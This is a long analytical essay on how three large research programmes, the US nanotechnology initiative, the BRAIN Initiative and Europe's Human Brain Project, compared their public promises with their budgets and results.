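Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and in 2003 Congress nearly ordered one. One version of a bill to make the NNI permanent would have required a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and how long it might take. According to The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, the final version instead required a study of "molecular self-assembly". Chemists already knew that molecules could arrange themselves in this way, without a machine to place them, as soap molecules do when they form a bubble.

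The NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented nanotechnology companies, had helped bring about the change. The New Atlantis reports that an Alliance official admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the people who complained as "denizens of their mom's basements". President George W. Bush signed the law on 3 December 2003, two days after the date on the Drexler and Smalley letters. The law authorised $3.7 billion over four years.

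The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, conducted a review anyway, since the law required it to assess the NNI regularly. In February 2005 its committee invited both supporters and sceptics of molecular manufacturing to a workshop. One reviewer, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution*, said that if the committee didn't look into the subject, "we can all go home!"

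*A Matter of Size*, the committee's 2006 report, concluded that self-assembly could produce simple materials and devices, but was unlikely to be enough for complicated products in large quantities. The committee took neither side on Drexler's proposal. Theorists could calculate how his proposed factory might perform, but nobody could reliably predict which reactions it could carry out, how fast it would run or how many errors it would make. The committee thought money should go to researchers who could link the theory to experimental demonstrations. This was close to a fair verdict on the whole dispute, but Smalley had died of lymphoma in October 2005, before the report was published.

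### Did the programme disown its own promise?

Drexler's supporters believed that the NNI had used his vision to win its money and then excluded him, and they had some evidence. An early planning document described the essence of nanotechnology as the ability to work "atom by atom". The White House fact sheet of 2000 listed making products from the bottom up among its hoped-for breakthroughs. As late as November 2003, Representative Michael Burgess told the House that the country was moving towards "an age of self-replication". Yet the Foresight Institute says that none of the billions went directly to molecular manufacturing. Works in Progress points out that the NNI soon defined nanotechnology by size alone, so researchers who made fine powders could qualify.

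Most chemists had never accepted Drexler's assemblers, and critics were attacking him in scientific magazines years before Joy wrote his essay. Roco had tried from the beginning to keep such claims out of the programme. The goals Clinton listed did not require assemblers, and almost all could be pursued with ordinary chemistry and physics. A field's leaders should correct popular claims about it that they think are false.

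The second account is more accurate about what officials promised, since none committed the government to building an assembler. But they had willingly used the imagery while it attracted support. The loudest denials came after Joy's essay, when the same imagery had begun to frighten people, and the industry lobbied against a study that might have shown the critics were right. A group confident in the science would have had little to fear from the study, except perhaps more publicity for grey goo.

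Drexler lost the most. *The incredible shrinking man* (Regis, 2004), a profile in *Wired*, describes him as the godfather of nanotechnology and an industry outcast. He lost authority, but this doesn't strictly count as a loss of credibility, because none of his promises was due yet. His colleagues seem to have feared for the field's reputation and tried to protect it by excluding the member whose claims attracted the most attention.

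Scientists and policymakers may have overestimated the danger. Mody writes in *The larger world of nano* that later research found public attitudes to nanotechnology differed from what these groups believed. He describes the public as enthusiastic but cautious.

### Checking the trillion dollars

The forecast of a $1 trillion market by 2015 looks like the easiest promise to check, and it appears to have come true. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (December 2015) cites an estimate that revenue from products containing nanotechnology was $731 billion in 2012, and a forecast by the consulting firm Lux Research that it would reach $4.4 trillion by 2018. Steady growth between those two figures would put 2015 revenue at about $1.8 trillion, well above the forecast.

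The estimated size of the nanotechnology market depends on what one counts. If a manufacturer puts $20 of nanoparticles into a $200 bumper, fits the bumper to a $30,000 car and sells 10 million cars, the total is $200 million for the nanoparticles, $2 billion for the bumpers or $300 billion for the cars.

| What is counted | Per car | Total "nanotechnology market" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The nanoparticles | $20 | $200 million |
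| The bumper | $200 | $2 billion |
| The whole car | $30,000 | $300 billion |

The largest of the three figures is 1,500 times the smallest, for the same cars, and none of them measures what nanotechnology was worth to the buyer. If the new bumper is worth $30 more than an ordinary one, the total benefit is $300 million.

Estimates in the trillions come from counting the finished product. Another market research company, BCC Research, used a much narrower definition and put the world market at about $26 billion in 2014, less than 3% of the promised trillion.

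The NSF's original forecast was also broad. Its 2001 breakdown included about $300 billion of semiconductors and $180 billion of medicines, which covered large parts of existing industries. By that method, the forecast was probably right. But a congressman who heard "a trillion-dollar market" would naturally have thought of new business created by the research, and there is no good evidence for anything close to that. Chip companies had been shrinking transistors for decades and would have taken them below 100 nanometres without the NNI. World chip sales alone came to about $335 billion in 2015, a third of the forecast trillion.

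### Budgets and outside reviews

| Fiscal year | Federal spending on nanotechnology |
| --- | --- |
| 2000 | $270 million |
| 2001 | $465 million |
| 2005 | over $1 billion |
| 2010 | $1.9 billion |
| 2015 | $1.5 billion (estimate) |
| 2025 | about $2.2 billion (request) |

Lane and Kalil complained in 2005 that funding had gone flat. The flat funding can't have been a punishment for missed goals, since almost none of the goals were due yet, and the budget later rose again.

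NNI spending fell by about a fifth in the five years after 2010, while the budget of NIH shrank by only about 3% and the NSF's grew slightly. General pressure on research budgets doesn't explain a gap that large. But most of the fall took place at the Defense Department, whose reported nanotechnology spending went from about $430 million in 2012 to $170 million in 2013. The NNI has no central budget. Its total is the sum of what each agency reports as nanotechnology, so a sudden drop at one agency may partly reflect a change in what that agency counts. None of the programme's main reviewers blamed broken promises for the fall.

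Congress continued to support the NNI. In 2008 the House voted 407 to 6 to renew the 2003 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2011). The Senate never acted on the bill, and later attempts to renew the law also failed, but agencies kept receiving money through their ordinary budgets. At a U.S. Senate hearing about a decade after the launch, one senator called the NNI "a very wise move". In 2020 the National Academies recommended continuing the programme with a sharper focus and warned that other countries were catching up.

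The Biden administration's request for 2025 was a record in nominal dollars. Adjusted for inflation, it was about a fifth below the 2010 level, though still more than twice the spending of 2001. For 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NSF by more than half and NIH by about 40%, which would have eliminated a great deal of nanotechnology research. The proposed cuts covered nearly every field of science, and Congress rejected cuts on that scale. The nanotechnology label has also lost some of its novelty. In 2025 the NSF began planning a successor to its network of shared nanotechnology laboratories, and put the word "quantum" first in the new name.

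### What the research delivered

More than twenty years have passed since Clinton's speech, so it is fair to check whether the goals in it and in the White House fact sheet were met.

| Hope in 2000 | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Library of Congress in a sugar cube | Roughly met. Six 2-terabyte memory cards take up about a cubic centimetre, and a common estimate for the text of the library's books is 10 terabytes |
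| Materials ten times stronger than steel and much lighter | Met only in the laboratory. In 2018 researchers in Beijing made bundles of carbon nanotubes this strong, a few centimetres long |
| Detecting tumours of a few cells | Not met in routine medicine |
| Doubling the efficiency of solar cells | Nearly met. Ordinary panels went from roughly 13% to 22% |
| Making products from atoms and molecules upwards | Not met for complex products |

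The memory industry deserves most of the credit for data storage the size of a sugar cube, and solar manufacturers deserve most of it for the solar panels. In materials, nanotechnology has usually brought modest improvements to existing products. Davies and Rejeski (2007) reported over 500 consumer products whose makers said they used nanotechnology. The Congressional Research Service described most of those on sale in 2015 as "evolutionary", including lighter car parts, clear sunscreen and better screens. Battery makers now add carbon nanotubes to electrodes to improve conductivity, which is useful but far from the new industrial revolution that the White House advertised.

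Medicine has produced the most impressive result. The blog post *A Progress Check* points out that the messenger RNA vaccines against Covid-19 depend on lipid nanoparticles, tiny balls of fat that carry the fragile RNA into cells. Hundreds of millions of people have received these vaccines. Much of the work on the particles took place in Vancouver, so the American programme deserves only part of the credit.

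Smalley's forecast was surprisingly accurate in one respect. In June 2019, twenty years after he testified, US regulators approved polatuzumab vedotin, an antibody that carries poison to lymphoma cells. It closely resembles the missile he described, though it came more from antibody research than from anything the NNI would have counted as its own work. Doctors gave it with chemotherapy, which Smalley had thought too blunt and hoped to see replaced, and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma still killed about 20,000 Americans that year. The National Cancer Institute had launched its own nanotechnology programme in 2004, with Smalley on the panel, when it was aiming to end death from cancer by 2015.

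Nobody has built a molecular assembler. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would be helping to overcome disease and poverty, and that forecast now looks badly wrong. Drexler's first step, designing new proteins, has gone much better. Scientists can now do this to order, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for doing so. Others fold strands of DNA into precise shapes, which Works in Progress describes as a promising way to build a molecular 3D printer.

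Chemists have also made simple molecular machines, and three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize for this work. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built a machine that moves along a molecular track, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them into a chain. It took hours to add each amino acid, while a human ribosome adds about two a second.

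## The BRAIN Initiative and its shift from cures to research tools

The BRAIN Initiative grew out of a meeting of neuroscientists and nanotechnology researchers at an English country house in September 2011. In the last session, Rafael Yuste of Columbia University proposed inventing ways to record "every spike from every neuron" in a neural circuit, a group of connected nerve cells that work together on a job such as detecting movement. A spike is the electrical pulse, about a millisecond long, that a nerve cell uses to signal to others. Yuste compared studying single cells to watching television one pixel at a time.

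Yuste (2017) recalls in *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative* that several people at the meeting called the idea impossible or too expensive, or said the data would "drown us". The geneticist George Church replied that critics had said the same about the Human Genome Project. That evening Church, Yuste and three others circulated a draft proposal for a Brain Activity Map.

### The Brain Activity Map

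The first proposals were about measurement. *Neural Circuit Mapping Project* (Yuste, Alivisatos and colleagues, 2012) set the ultimate goal of recording all the activity of every neuron in the brain at the same time. A companion article, *The Brain Activity Map Project and the Challenge of Functional Connectomics* (2012), called for an international effort to record complete circuits, which it said "could prove" invaluable for understanding how brains work and how they go wrong.

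In March 2013 Alivisatos (2013) and ten co-authors added a timetable. They wrote that it should be possible to monitor or control tens of thousands of neurons within five years, and at least ten times as many by year 10. By year 15 they expected to observe a million, enough to cover the whole brain of a zebrafish or several areas of a mouse's cortex, the brain's outer layer. They were much more careful about medicine, writing that their tools "may lead to new approaches" to disorders such as epilepsy, depression and dementia. Yuste was equally cautious in Alzforum's *Proposed Brain Activity Map Seeks to Crack Neuronal Code* (2013), where he qualified his mention of Alzheimer's with "perhaps".

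Much of the talk of cures came from Washington. The proposal went to Tom Kalil, who had helped win money for nanotechnology under President Clinton and now worked in President Obama's science office. In August 2012, shortly after NASA landed a rover on Mars, Kalil opened a meeting with the scientists by pointing at a model of the rover and asking, as Yuste remembers it, "Why can't we cure schizophrenia?" Robert Cooper had similarly pressed Robert Kahn for a product at DARPA in 1983.

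### What Obama promised

On 2 April 2013 Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative and asked Congress for about $100 million for its first year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) lists $50 million from DARPA, $40 million from NIH and $20 million from the National Science Foundation, which adds up to $110 million. The long-term aim was for researchers to learn how to "treat, cure, and even prevent" brain diseases, with epilepsy, brain injuries and Alzheimer's given as examples.

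Obama (2013), in *Remarks on Science and Technology*, also mentioned autism, stroke, Parkinson's disease and post-traumatic stress disorder. He presented most of the medical benefits as hopes, asking his audience to "imagine" doctors reversing brain injuries and saying "that's what we're hoping for". He warned that the work would not be easy and gave no date. His firmest commitment was to give scientists the tools for "a dynamic picture of the brain in action". He was less careful about what would follow from those tools, correcting himself mid-sentence from saying the knowledge "could be" transformative to saying it "will be".

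Listeners could easily hear the president's speech as a promise of cures. PBS reported that he said the project would give scientists the knowledge to cure diseases like Alzheimer's. In the speech, he had only named Alzheimer's as a disease that nobody could yet cure.

His economic claim was harder to defend. Obama said that every dollar spent on mapping the human genome had returned $140 to the economy. The figure comes from Battelle, a research organisation, which credited $3.8 billion of public spending with about $800 billion of economic impact, or $140 per dollar after adjusting for inflation. Battelle was adding up the output of a whole industry and its suppliers. Calling that total a return on the genome project assumes that none of it would have happened otherwise, and that the people and money involved would have been idle. Counting a whole car as a nanotechnology product is a similar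 mistake. The clearest overpromise of the launch probably came from Alivisatos and the other proposers, who went further than Obama and wrote that they expected comparable economic effects from the Brain Activity Map.

### Early objections

The Human Genome Project had a clear end point, because the genome has about three billion letters and researchers would know when they had read them. Brain activity changes from one second to the next, so no recording of it is ever complete. Practical Neurology's *The Brain Activity Map* listed two main arguments against the brain project, one of which was that its conceptual goals were less well defined than those of the genome project.

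It was also unclear what anyone would do with the recordings. One critic quoted in *Obama to Unveil Initiative to Map the Human Brain* wanted scientists to work out what needed measuring before they built the instruments, because technology "ought to follow the concepts". *Input clustering and the microscale structure of local circuits*, a 2014 paper, contains a blunter objection, "what is the question?", about the "mountain of data" that the new tools seemed likely to produce.

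The roundworm *C. elegans* was a good example for the critics. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a nearly complete diagram of their connections since 1986, but they still can't derive most of the worm's behaviour from the diagram.

Supporters answered that instruments often come before ideas, and often cited Galileo's telescope. Better electrodes and microscopes are useful whatever question a neuroscientist is asking, so the objection is weak against a programme of tool-building. It is much stronger against the goal of recording every spike, which is only worth the expense if somebody can make sense of the result. The problem persists. In 2021 *In Silico* asked how to design a brain activity map that would lead to "conclusive understanding", and recommended starting with several competing theories.

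Other people thought the money was too small for the claims. Ritter (2013) pointed out that $100 million was less than a fifth of what NASA spent a year studying the sun. Fernandez, in *BRAIN Is Not Enough*, argued that the initiative needed more funding and better goals "to live up to the hype", and that it was hardly comparable to Apollo or the genome project. At $100 million a year, the initiative would have taken 38 years to spend what the genome project cost.

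### The panel's plan

Francis Collins, the director of NIH, handed the planning to a group of 15 scientists led by Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University and William Newsome of Stanford. Three of the group, Karl Deisseroth, John Donoghue and Terrence Sejnowski, had signed the March 2013 article, so not all its members were outsiders. Yuste writes that none of the originators took part, which made him sad but avoided a conflict of interest. This is true if "originators" means the five who wrote the first draft in England.

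The panel held four workshops, published a preliminary version for comment, and finished NIH's *BRAIN 2025* (2014) in June of the following year. It set seven goals:

1. Identify the types of cell in the brain.
2. Map the connections between them.
3. Record their activity.
4. Change that activity, to test what it causes.
5. Develop theories and ways to analyse the data.
6. Study the human brain directly.
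7. Combine all of this to explain thought, emotion and behaviour.

The first five years, from fiscal 2016, would go mainly to building tools and the next five mainly to using them. Including two start-up years, the programme would last twelve years.

None of the seven goals was to cure a disease by a certain date. The panel described the initiative as a search for general brain mechanisms, "not as a clinically-directed endeavor", and left clinical research to the NIH institutes that already did it. It said new treatments were "likely to emerge", but only "in the longer term". It added that the initiative had been seen this way "from its inception". The scientists had seen it this way, but the White House had put treatment and cure in the second paragraph of its fact sheet.

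The panel explained why knowledge of healthy circuits should eventually help patients. The main drug for Parkinson's disease loses its effect over time. Researchers who understood the brain's movement circuits developed deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that deliver small pulses of current. This can restore movement for several years. In psychiatry, by contrast, the panel wrote that no fundamentally new class of drug had appeared since the 1970s, largely because nobody knew how the circuits worked or how the existing drugs acted on them. This is a reasonable argument for doing basic research first, but one example can't show how often that approach will work or how long it will take.

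The panel also took the critics' objections seriously. It made theory one of the main goals, and it proposed testing the critics' doubt in animals small enough to make the experiment feasible. Researchers would record every neuron in a worm or a fly larva during natural behaviour, then see whether anyone could explain what the animal did.

In other respects the panel was bolder than Yuste's group. It wanted instruments that could record one to ten million neurons in a behaving mammal by 2025, whereas Yuste's group had expected the Brain Activity Map to reach one million in about 2028. The panel asked for $400 million a year by 2020 and $500 million a year after that, for a total of $4.5 billion. It admitted that it had not done a detailed cost analysis and warned that researchers would not meet every milestone on time.

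The panel cut back the medical promise before it could fail, and largely returned the programme to what the scientists had first proposed. It had an advantage over Kahn at DARPA, who had to supply dates to get his money. The president had already committed himself in public when the panel began its plan, which it had a year to write.

Not everyone who spoke for the programme adopted the change. On the day Collins accepted the report, NIH (2014) quoted him predicting "new treatments and even cures", and he called the initiative a "moon shot". He gave no date, so nobody can say the prediction has failed. The public probably heard it, but few people outside neuroscience will have read the panel's report.

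### What exists now

| Goal in *BRAIN 2025* | Result |
| --- | --- |
| First-draft census of cell types in all major regions of the mouse brain by 2025 | Met in 2023 |
| Census of selected regions of monkey and human brains by 2025 | Met in draft in 2023 |
| Detailed wiring maps of key areas in several individual animals by 2025 | Partly met |
| Instruments to record 1 to 10 million neurons in a behaving mammal by 2025 | Met at the bottom of the range, at low speed |
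| New treatments "in the longer term" | Small early trials |

Much of the evidence for these results comes from John Ngai, who directs the programme and has an interest in presenting it well, but the cell atlases are public and other scientists use them. In *BRAIN @ 10*, Ngai (2024) reports that researchers sequenced genetic material from more than 32 million cells and found over 5,000 types in the mouse brain. NIH had planned to spend $250 million on this cell census over five years from 2017, according to *The NIH BRAIN Initiative*. The census is the initiative's clearest success, and researchers studying Alzheimer's already use its methods. But it is still far from explaining how the brain works. Ngai concedes that "for the most part" scientists still do not understand the brain's computational logic, which Obama had hoped they would when he spoke of learning "how we think".

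Wiring maps have advanced further than the panel might have expected. It cited an estimate that tracing every connection in one cubic millimetre of cortex would take 10,000 person-years and cost over $100 million. In 2025 a large American consortium published a map of roughly that volume of mouse cortex, about 0.2% of a mouse's brain. Software did most of the tracing, though people still have to correct many of its errors. Researchers have also mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly.

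Recording has improved more in the number of neurons covered than in the detail captured. When the panel met, researchers could typically record from tens or hundreds of neurons at once. In 2021 a group at Rockefeller University imaged about a million in a mouse's cortex, but only about twice a second. A spike is over in a millisecond, so they saw the slow chemical glow that follows a burst of spikes but missed the individual spikes. A million neurons is also only about 1% of a mouse's brain. *Whole brain cellular-level activity mapping in a second*, an early commentary on the proposal, predicted that this kind of mapping was within reach in zebrafish but might not come to mammals "for quite a while", which was about right. Nobody is close to Yuste's ultimate goal in humans, who have about 86 billion neurons.

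Treatments are at an early stage. Implants that turn brain signals into speech have let some paralysed people communicate. The NIH BRAIN Initiative describes one study in which 9 of 12 stroke patients moved better after deep brain stimulation combined with physical therapy. Other small studies have tested stimulation for depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and addiction. Ngai says all of this needs larger trials. These are useful results for a programme that promised no treatments by now, but they fall short of the hopes of April 2013, and the initiative has not produced a cure for any of the diseases Obama named.

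### The budget and the Cures Act

NIH awarded the first BRAIN grants, totaling $46 million, in September 2014, as The Nation's *Can Big Government Solve the Mysteries of Autism and Alzheimer's Disease?* reported. By the end of 2019, NIH had invested about $1.3 billion, according to its *Goals of ACD BRAIN Initiative Working Group 2.0 and Neuroethics Subgroup*.

Congress gives NIH a base allocation for the programme each year, and since 2017 it has added money from the 21st Century Cures Act, which also funded the Cancer Moonshot. The Act set the extra amount for every year to 2026 in advance. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, from The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site.

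| Fiscal year | Base allocation | Cures Act | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The initiative's budget fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025. The whole drop of $359 million came from scheduled cuts in Cures Act funding. Congress had fixed those amounts in December 2016, when the panel's ten-year plan had barely started, so legislators can't have been punishing the initiative for results that were not yet due. General pressure on NIH does not explain the drop, since the agency's total funding fell by only about $276 million out of $47 billion in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

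The answer changes if the comparison starts in 2022. Between then and 2025, the Cures Act money fell by only $61 million, while the base allocation fell by $238 million, about four-fifths of the total loss. Congress had cut the base in 2023, just as the Cures Act money jumped by $298 million. The total still rose by $60 million that year, so Congress probably saw one as a substitute for the other. But when the Cures Act money shrank in 2024, Congress chose not to restore the base.

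That choice could reflect fading enthusiasm for the programme or, equally, the caps on domestic spending that also squeezed the Moonshot. NIH's explanation of the cuts mentions no legislator or official who complained of unmet promises, but this is weak evidence against fading enthusiasm, because an agency is unlikely to publicise such a complaint about itself. Congress's $4 million increase to the base for 2026 is slightly stronger evidence.

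After the cut, NIH funded about 60% fewer BRAIN projects in 2024, Ngai told the Society for Neuroscience's magazine in *BRAIN Initiative Celebrates 10-Year Anniversary*. Yet from 2022 to 2025 the programme received an average of $506 million a year, almost exactly the $500 million the panel had asked for, though inflation had reduced its value. Funding rose sharply and then fell, which is a bad way to fund laboratories that hire people for years at a time.

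The Cures Act money ended with fiscal 2026, which takes away another $195 million. In The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*, a former adviser to the programme says this "was not a surprise". In the letter, 150 organisations asked for a base of $468 million, the same as in 2022.

### Treatments return to the plan

In November 2025 the initiative published a road map for its next ten years. The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers 'dream big' amid shifts in leadership, funding* lists its four priorities: linking the programme's databases, developing therapies for particular circuits, studying the human brain, and connecting neuroscience with artificial intelligence. The programme also wants to support the first human tests of new technologies.

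Treatments have therefore moved from a long-term hope to one of the main goals. This is more justified than it was in 2013, because the early trials now exist. The road map does not promise a cure by a given date. But in 2024 Ngai had already described the programme's mission as using knowledge of the brain "to develop cures", which is closer to Obama's language than to the panel's.

Outside scientists had led the groups that produced the programme's two earlier strategy reports. For this plan, Ngai surveyed about 100 people who work for the initiative in some capacity, told them to "dream big", and then showed the results to outside researchers. J. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, found the road map thoughtful but vague about how the programme would reach its goals. "It doesn't give you something to argue with," he said. *BRAIN 2025*, by contrast, included dozens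 of dated milestones.

Two members of the 2014 panel were also doubtful, mostly because of politics. Eve Marder of Brandeis University thought planning ten years ahead might be a waste of time when nobody knew what would happen to science funding in the next year. Joshua Sanes of Harvard thought human studies would be the most exciting area of basic neuroscience in the coming decade, but he guessed that the United States would not achieve the new goals within ten years if things went on as they were. The government had just removed one of the initiative's two co-directors, and an acting director had held the other post since June 2024.

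## The Human Brain Project and the promised simulation of a brain

On 22 July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that he would simulate a human brain in a computer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and he offered to send a hologram to address the conference if he succeeded. In 2019 *The Atlantic* marked the talk's tenth anniversary with an article called *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise*.

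Markram had earned his reputation as an experimenter. In 1994 he became the first scientist to record from two living neurons at once, and in 2005 he founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne to simulate a small piece of rat cortex on a supercomputer supplied by IBM. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, he also suggested that a simulated human brain would speed up the search for drugs, replace some animal experiments, help to explain Alzheimer's and perhaps be conscious. Markram, whose son is autistic, also hoped a simulation would let him see the world as his son does.

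In 2015 Blue Brain released a simulation of about 30,000 rat neurons, and a human brain has nearly three million times as many. Markram had said "if we do succeed", so his statement was a forecast rather than a commitment, but it was far stronger than his results could support.

### How the Commission chose it

The European Commission, worried that Europe was falling behind the United States in computing, began planning a competition in 2009 for "flagship" projects that would last ten years and cost about €1 billion each. Christoph Ebell, who later became the Human Brain Project's executive director, told Scientific American that Markram gave the officials "exactly what they wanted to hear". He said that in meetings someone would ask for a more exciting text, the promises would grow, and soon even the scientists were repeating them.

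A jury of 25 experts, whose names the Commission kept secret, picked two winners from six finalists. At least one juror was a neuroscientist, but the others came from different fields. On 28 January 2013 the Commission announced that the winners were the Human Brain Project and a project on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick.

The Commission exaggerated too. Its press release, *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (2013), announced that each winner was "set to receive one billion euros". Science|Business' *Two biggest research projects in EU history get €2B go-ahead* (2013) even described the money as guaranteed. But *Billion-euro brain simulation and graphene projects win European funds* (Abbott, 2013) had reported a few days earlier that the Commission would pay only about half a billion to each. Scientists who wanted to join were supposed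 to raise the rest from national governments and other funders.

### The contract and the talk

The project's contract was worded much more carefully than Markram's claims. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the first grant agreement covered only a start-up phase, in which the partners would build early versions of six computing platforms. One was for brain simulation, and the others were for work such as sharing data and testing brain models in robots.

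| Source | Claim | Kind of statement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markram, 2009 | A simulated human brain within ten years | Forecast | Not achieved |
| First grant agreement | Early versions of six platforms by the end of the start-up phase | Commitment | Released in 2016, as the phase ended |
| First grant agreement | "Ultimately to emulate" the brain's computational capabilities | Hope, with no date | Not achieved |
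| European Commission, 2013 | €1 billion over ten years | Forecast | €607 million |

The project did not break its contract by failing to simulate a brain. Its leaders defended it on this ground, telling critics that it had always been a technology project and that people had misunderstood. Nautilus wrote that this was hard to reconcile with the publicity that had sold the idea. Markram also repeated the ten-year forecast while directing the project, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. In the same article, Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved in the project, doubts that it would have won its money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

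### What a cell-by-cell simulation would have required

Markram wanted to simulate individual neurons, including their electrical activity and even the genes switching on and off inside them. To do that, researchers would need to know how each type of cell behaves, which cells connect to which, how strong each connection is and how learning changes it.

Almost none of the information needed for the simulation existed. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, pointed out that nobody had a detailed wiring map to guide it, or even a common format for combining data from different laboratories. The 2025 map of mouse cortex still covers less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, so storing ten numbers for each would require a thousand trillion numbers.

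Speed was another obstacle. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, write that today's supercomputers typically need several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large, detailed network. At five minutes per simulated second, one simulated day would take 300 days, which makes it very hard to study learning.

Faster computers might solve that problem, but scientists still wouldn't know what to put in the model. Nautilus compares the difficulty with weather forecasting. Forecasters don't track every molecule of air, because they know from physics that pressure and temperature are enough. Neuroscientists have no comparable theory of which details matter. Eve Marder, who helped plan the American brain programme, warned that the modellers would have to make up many of the details they lacked, and would then have a model "as complex as the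 biological system, but wrong".

Scientists in the project replied that only large simulations could connect the behaviour of single neurons with that of a whole animal, and that other researchers could use them to test ideas without experimenting on animals. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist interviewed for the *Atlantic* article, thought this was circular, because researchers would need to understand the brain very well before they could build a simulation good enough to test ideas on. Her objection is persuasive against the plan to simulate a complete human brain by a fixed date, but much weaker against small models that scientists keep correcting with new experiments. Hardly any of the critics opposed such models.

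### The open letter

Some neuroscientists refused from the start to join the project. Others, including Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent, joined despite disagreeing with "certain promises used to sell it". They hoped to work out the details together later and thought such a large opportunity was unlikely to come again.

In spring 2014 the project's three-man executive committee, led by Markram, published its plans for the next phase. The committee had removed the programme on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and decision-making. The 18 scientists leading that work resigned.

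Zachary Mainen in Lisbon and Alexandre Pouget in Geneva organised the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which the Commission received on 7 July. According to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014), 154 European neuroscientists had signed it. By September it had more than 750 signatures, and the total later passed 800.

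The signatories complained that the project was too narrow, badly governed and closed to outsiders. The Commission was about to review it before renewing its funding, and the signatories demanded that the review be transparent and cover both the science and the management. If the Commission couldn't provide such a review, they wanted it to give the money to neuroscience more broadly, preferably through grants for individual scientists' own ideas. If it refused that as well, they would not apply for the "partnering projects" that were meant to supply about half of the budget, and would urge colleagues not to apply either.

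The boycott was a serious threat because the project needed these scientists' grants and data. Frégnac and Laurent warned that its planned databases could end up empty without them.

The signatories had never believed the forecast, and they objected in 2014, before any of the important deadlines had passed, because the project had begun to hurt them. The executive committee had cut their part of the work, and many feared that the project would draw money away from the rest of European neuroscience. Most American biomedical scientists had kept quiet about the 1976 cancer target while they stood to gain from the money, but European neuroscientists were losing their share. The coming review also gave the signatories a good moment to act.

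### The mediation

The project's leaders said they were "saddened" by the letter and invited the signatories to talk, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. In September 2014 the board of directors agreed to mediation. Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, chaired a committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project.

The committee published its report in March 2015 and agreed with the critics on almost every point. Not all its members were neutral outsiders; Peter Dayan of University College London, for example, had signed the open letter. But Jülich was one of the project's own partners, and only two of the 27 members dissented.

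Much of the report was about who held power in the project. Markram chaired all the decision-making bodies and sat on the boards that were supposed to advise him. He and other board members had also approved money for their own projects. Dayan said he couldn't remember a project of this size that was so badly run.

The committee judged whole-brain simulation premature. It told the project to choose concrete objectives it could reach with the time and money available, to bring back cognitive neuroscience and to describe its aims honestly. It also blamed the project for "unrealistic expectations" that had led to a "loss of scientific credibility". None of the other four programmes produced such a direct official statement that exaggerated promises had done damage. But this was the committee's judgement, and it had not measured anyone's trust. Many neuroscientists had distrusted the project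 before it began.

Most of the project's directors disliked the advice but accepted it. According to *Brain Project Needs a Re-Think* (2015), a *Nature* editorial, they felt it would turn a "visionary project into an average one", and they called simulation the project's "unique selling point". They had already voted in February to dissolve the executive committee, and a board of 22 members replaced it. Mainen told Science|Business that he wasn't sure what difference this would make in practice.

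Markram lost control of the programme he had founded. The new leaders restored the cognitive research, opened some of the budget to outside applicants and concentrated on software and data. Markram lost authority partly because he had lost credibility, but the directors removed him from the executive a month before the report appeared, when the main complaint was that he held too much power. Exaggeration contributed more to the change in the project's aims than to his removal. Markram later told *The Atlantic* that "political resistance" had slowed the work without stopping it.

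The critics never persuaded the Commission to move the money elsewhere, and the project ran for its full ten years.

### What it delivered by 2023

The project ended in September 2023, having received €607 million. Pipa and colleagues describe the whole sum as EU funding, but the project's final report, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, says the total includes contributions from partners. Scientific American puts the EU's share at €406 million, which leaves about €201 million from others.

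If each side was meant to provide half a billion euros, the EU fell short by about €94 million and the partners by about €299 million. Lost credibility may explain some of the partners' shortfall, since hundreds of scientists had threatened not to apply. In March 2015 Research Professional News reported that the mediators had found national funding agencies reluctant to take part. But those agencies may have had other priorities, and Frégnac and Laurent had already described the agencies' half of the money as "entirely hypothetical" in 2014.

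More than 500 researchers at 155 institutions produced 3,137 publications, 2,252 of them journal articles. The most useful results are probably these:

- A detailed atlas of the human brain, with maps of more than 200 areas that take account of differences between people.
- EBRAINS, an online collection of data, models and about 160 software tools. It had 8,475 users by September 2023.
- Computer models of individual epilepsy patients' brains, to help surgeons find where seizures begin. A trial in France enrolled 356 people, and its results were still pending when the assessment was written in July 2024.
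- Public access to two computers with brain-like circuits, both of which existed before the project.

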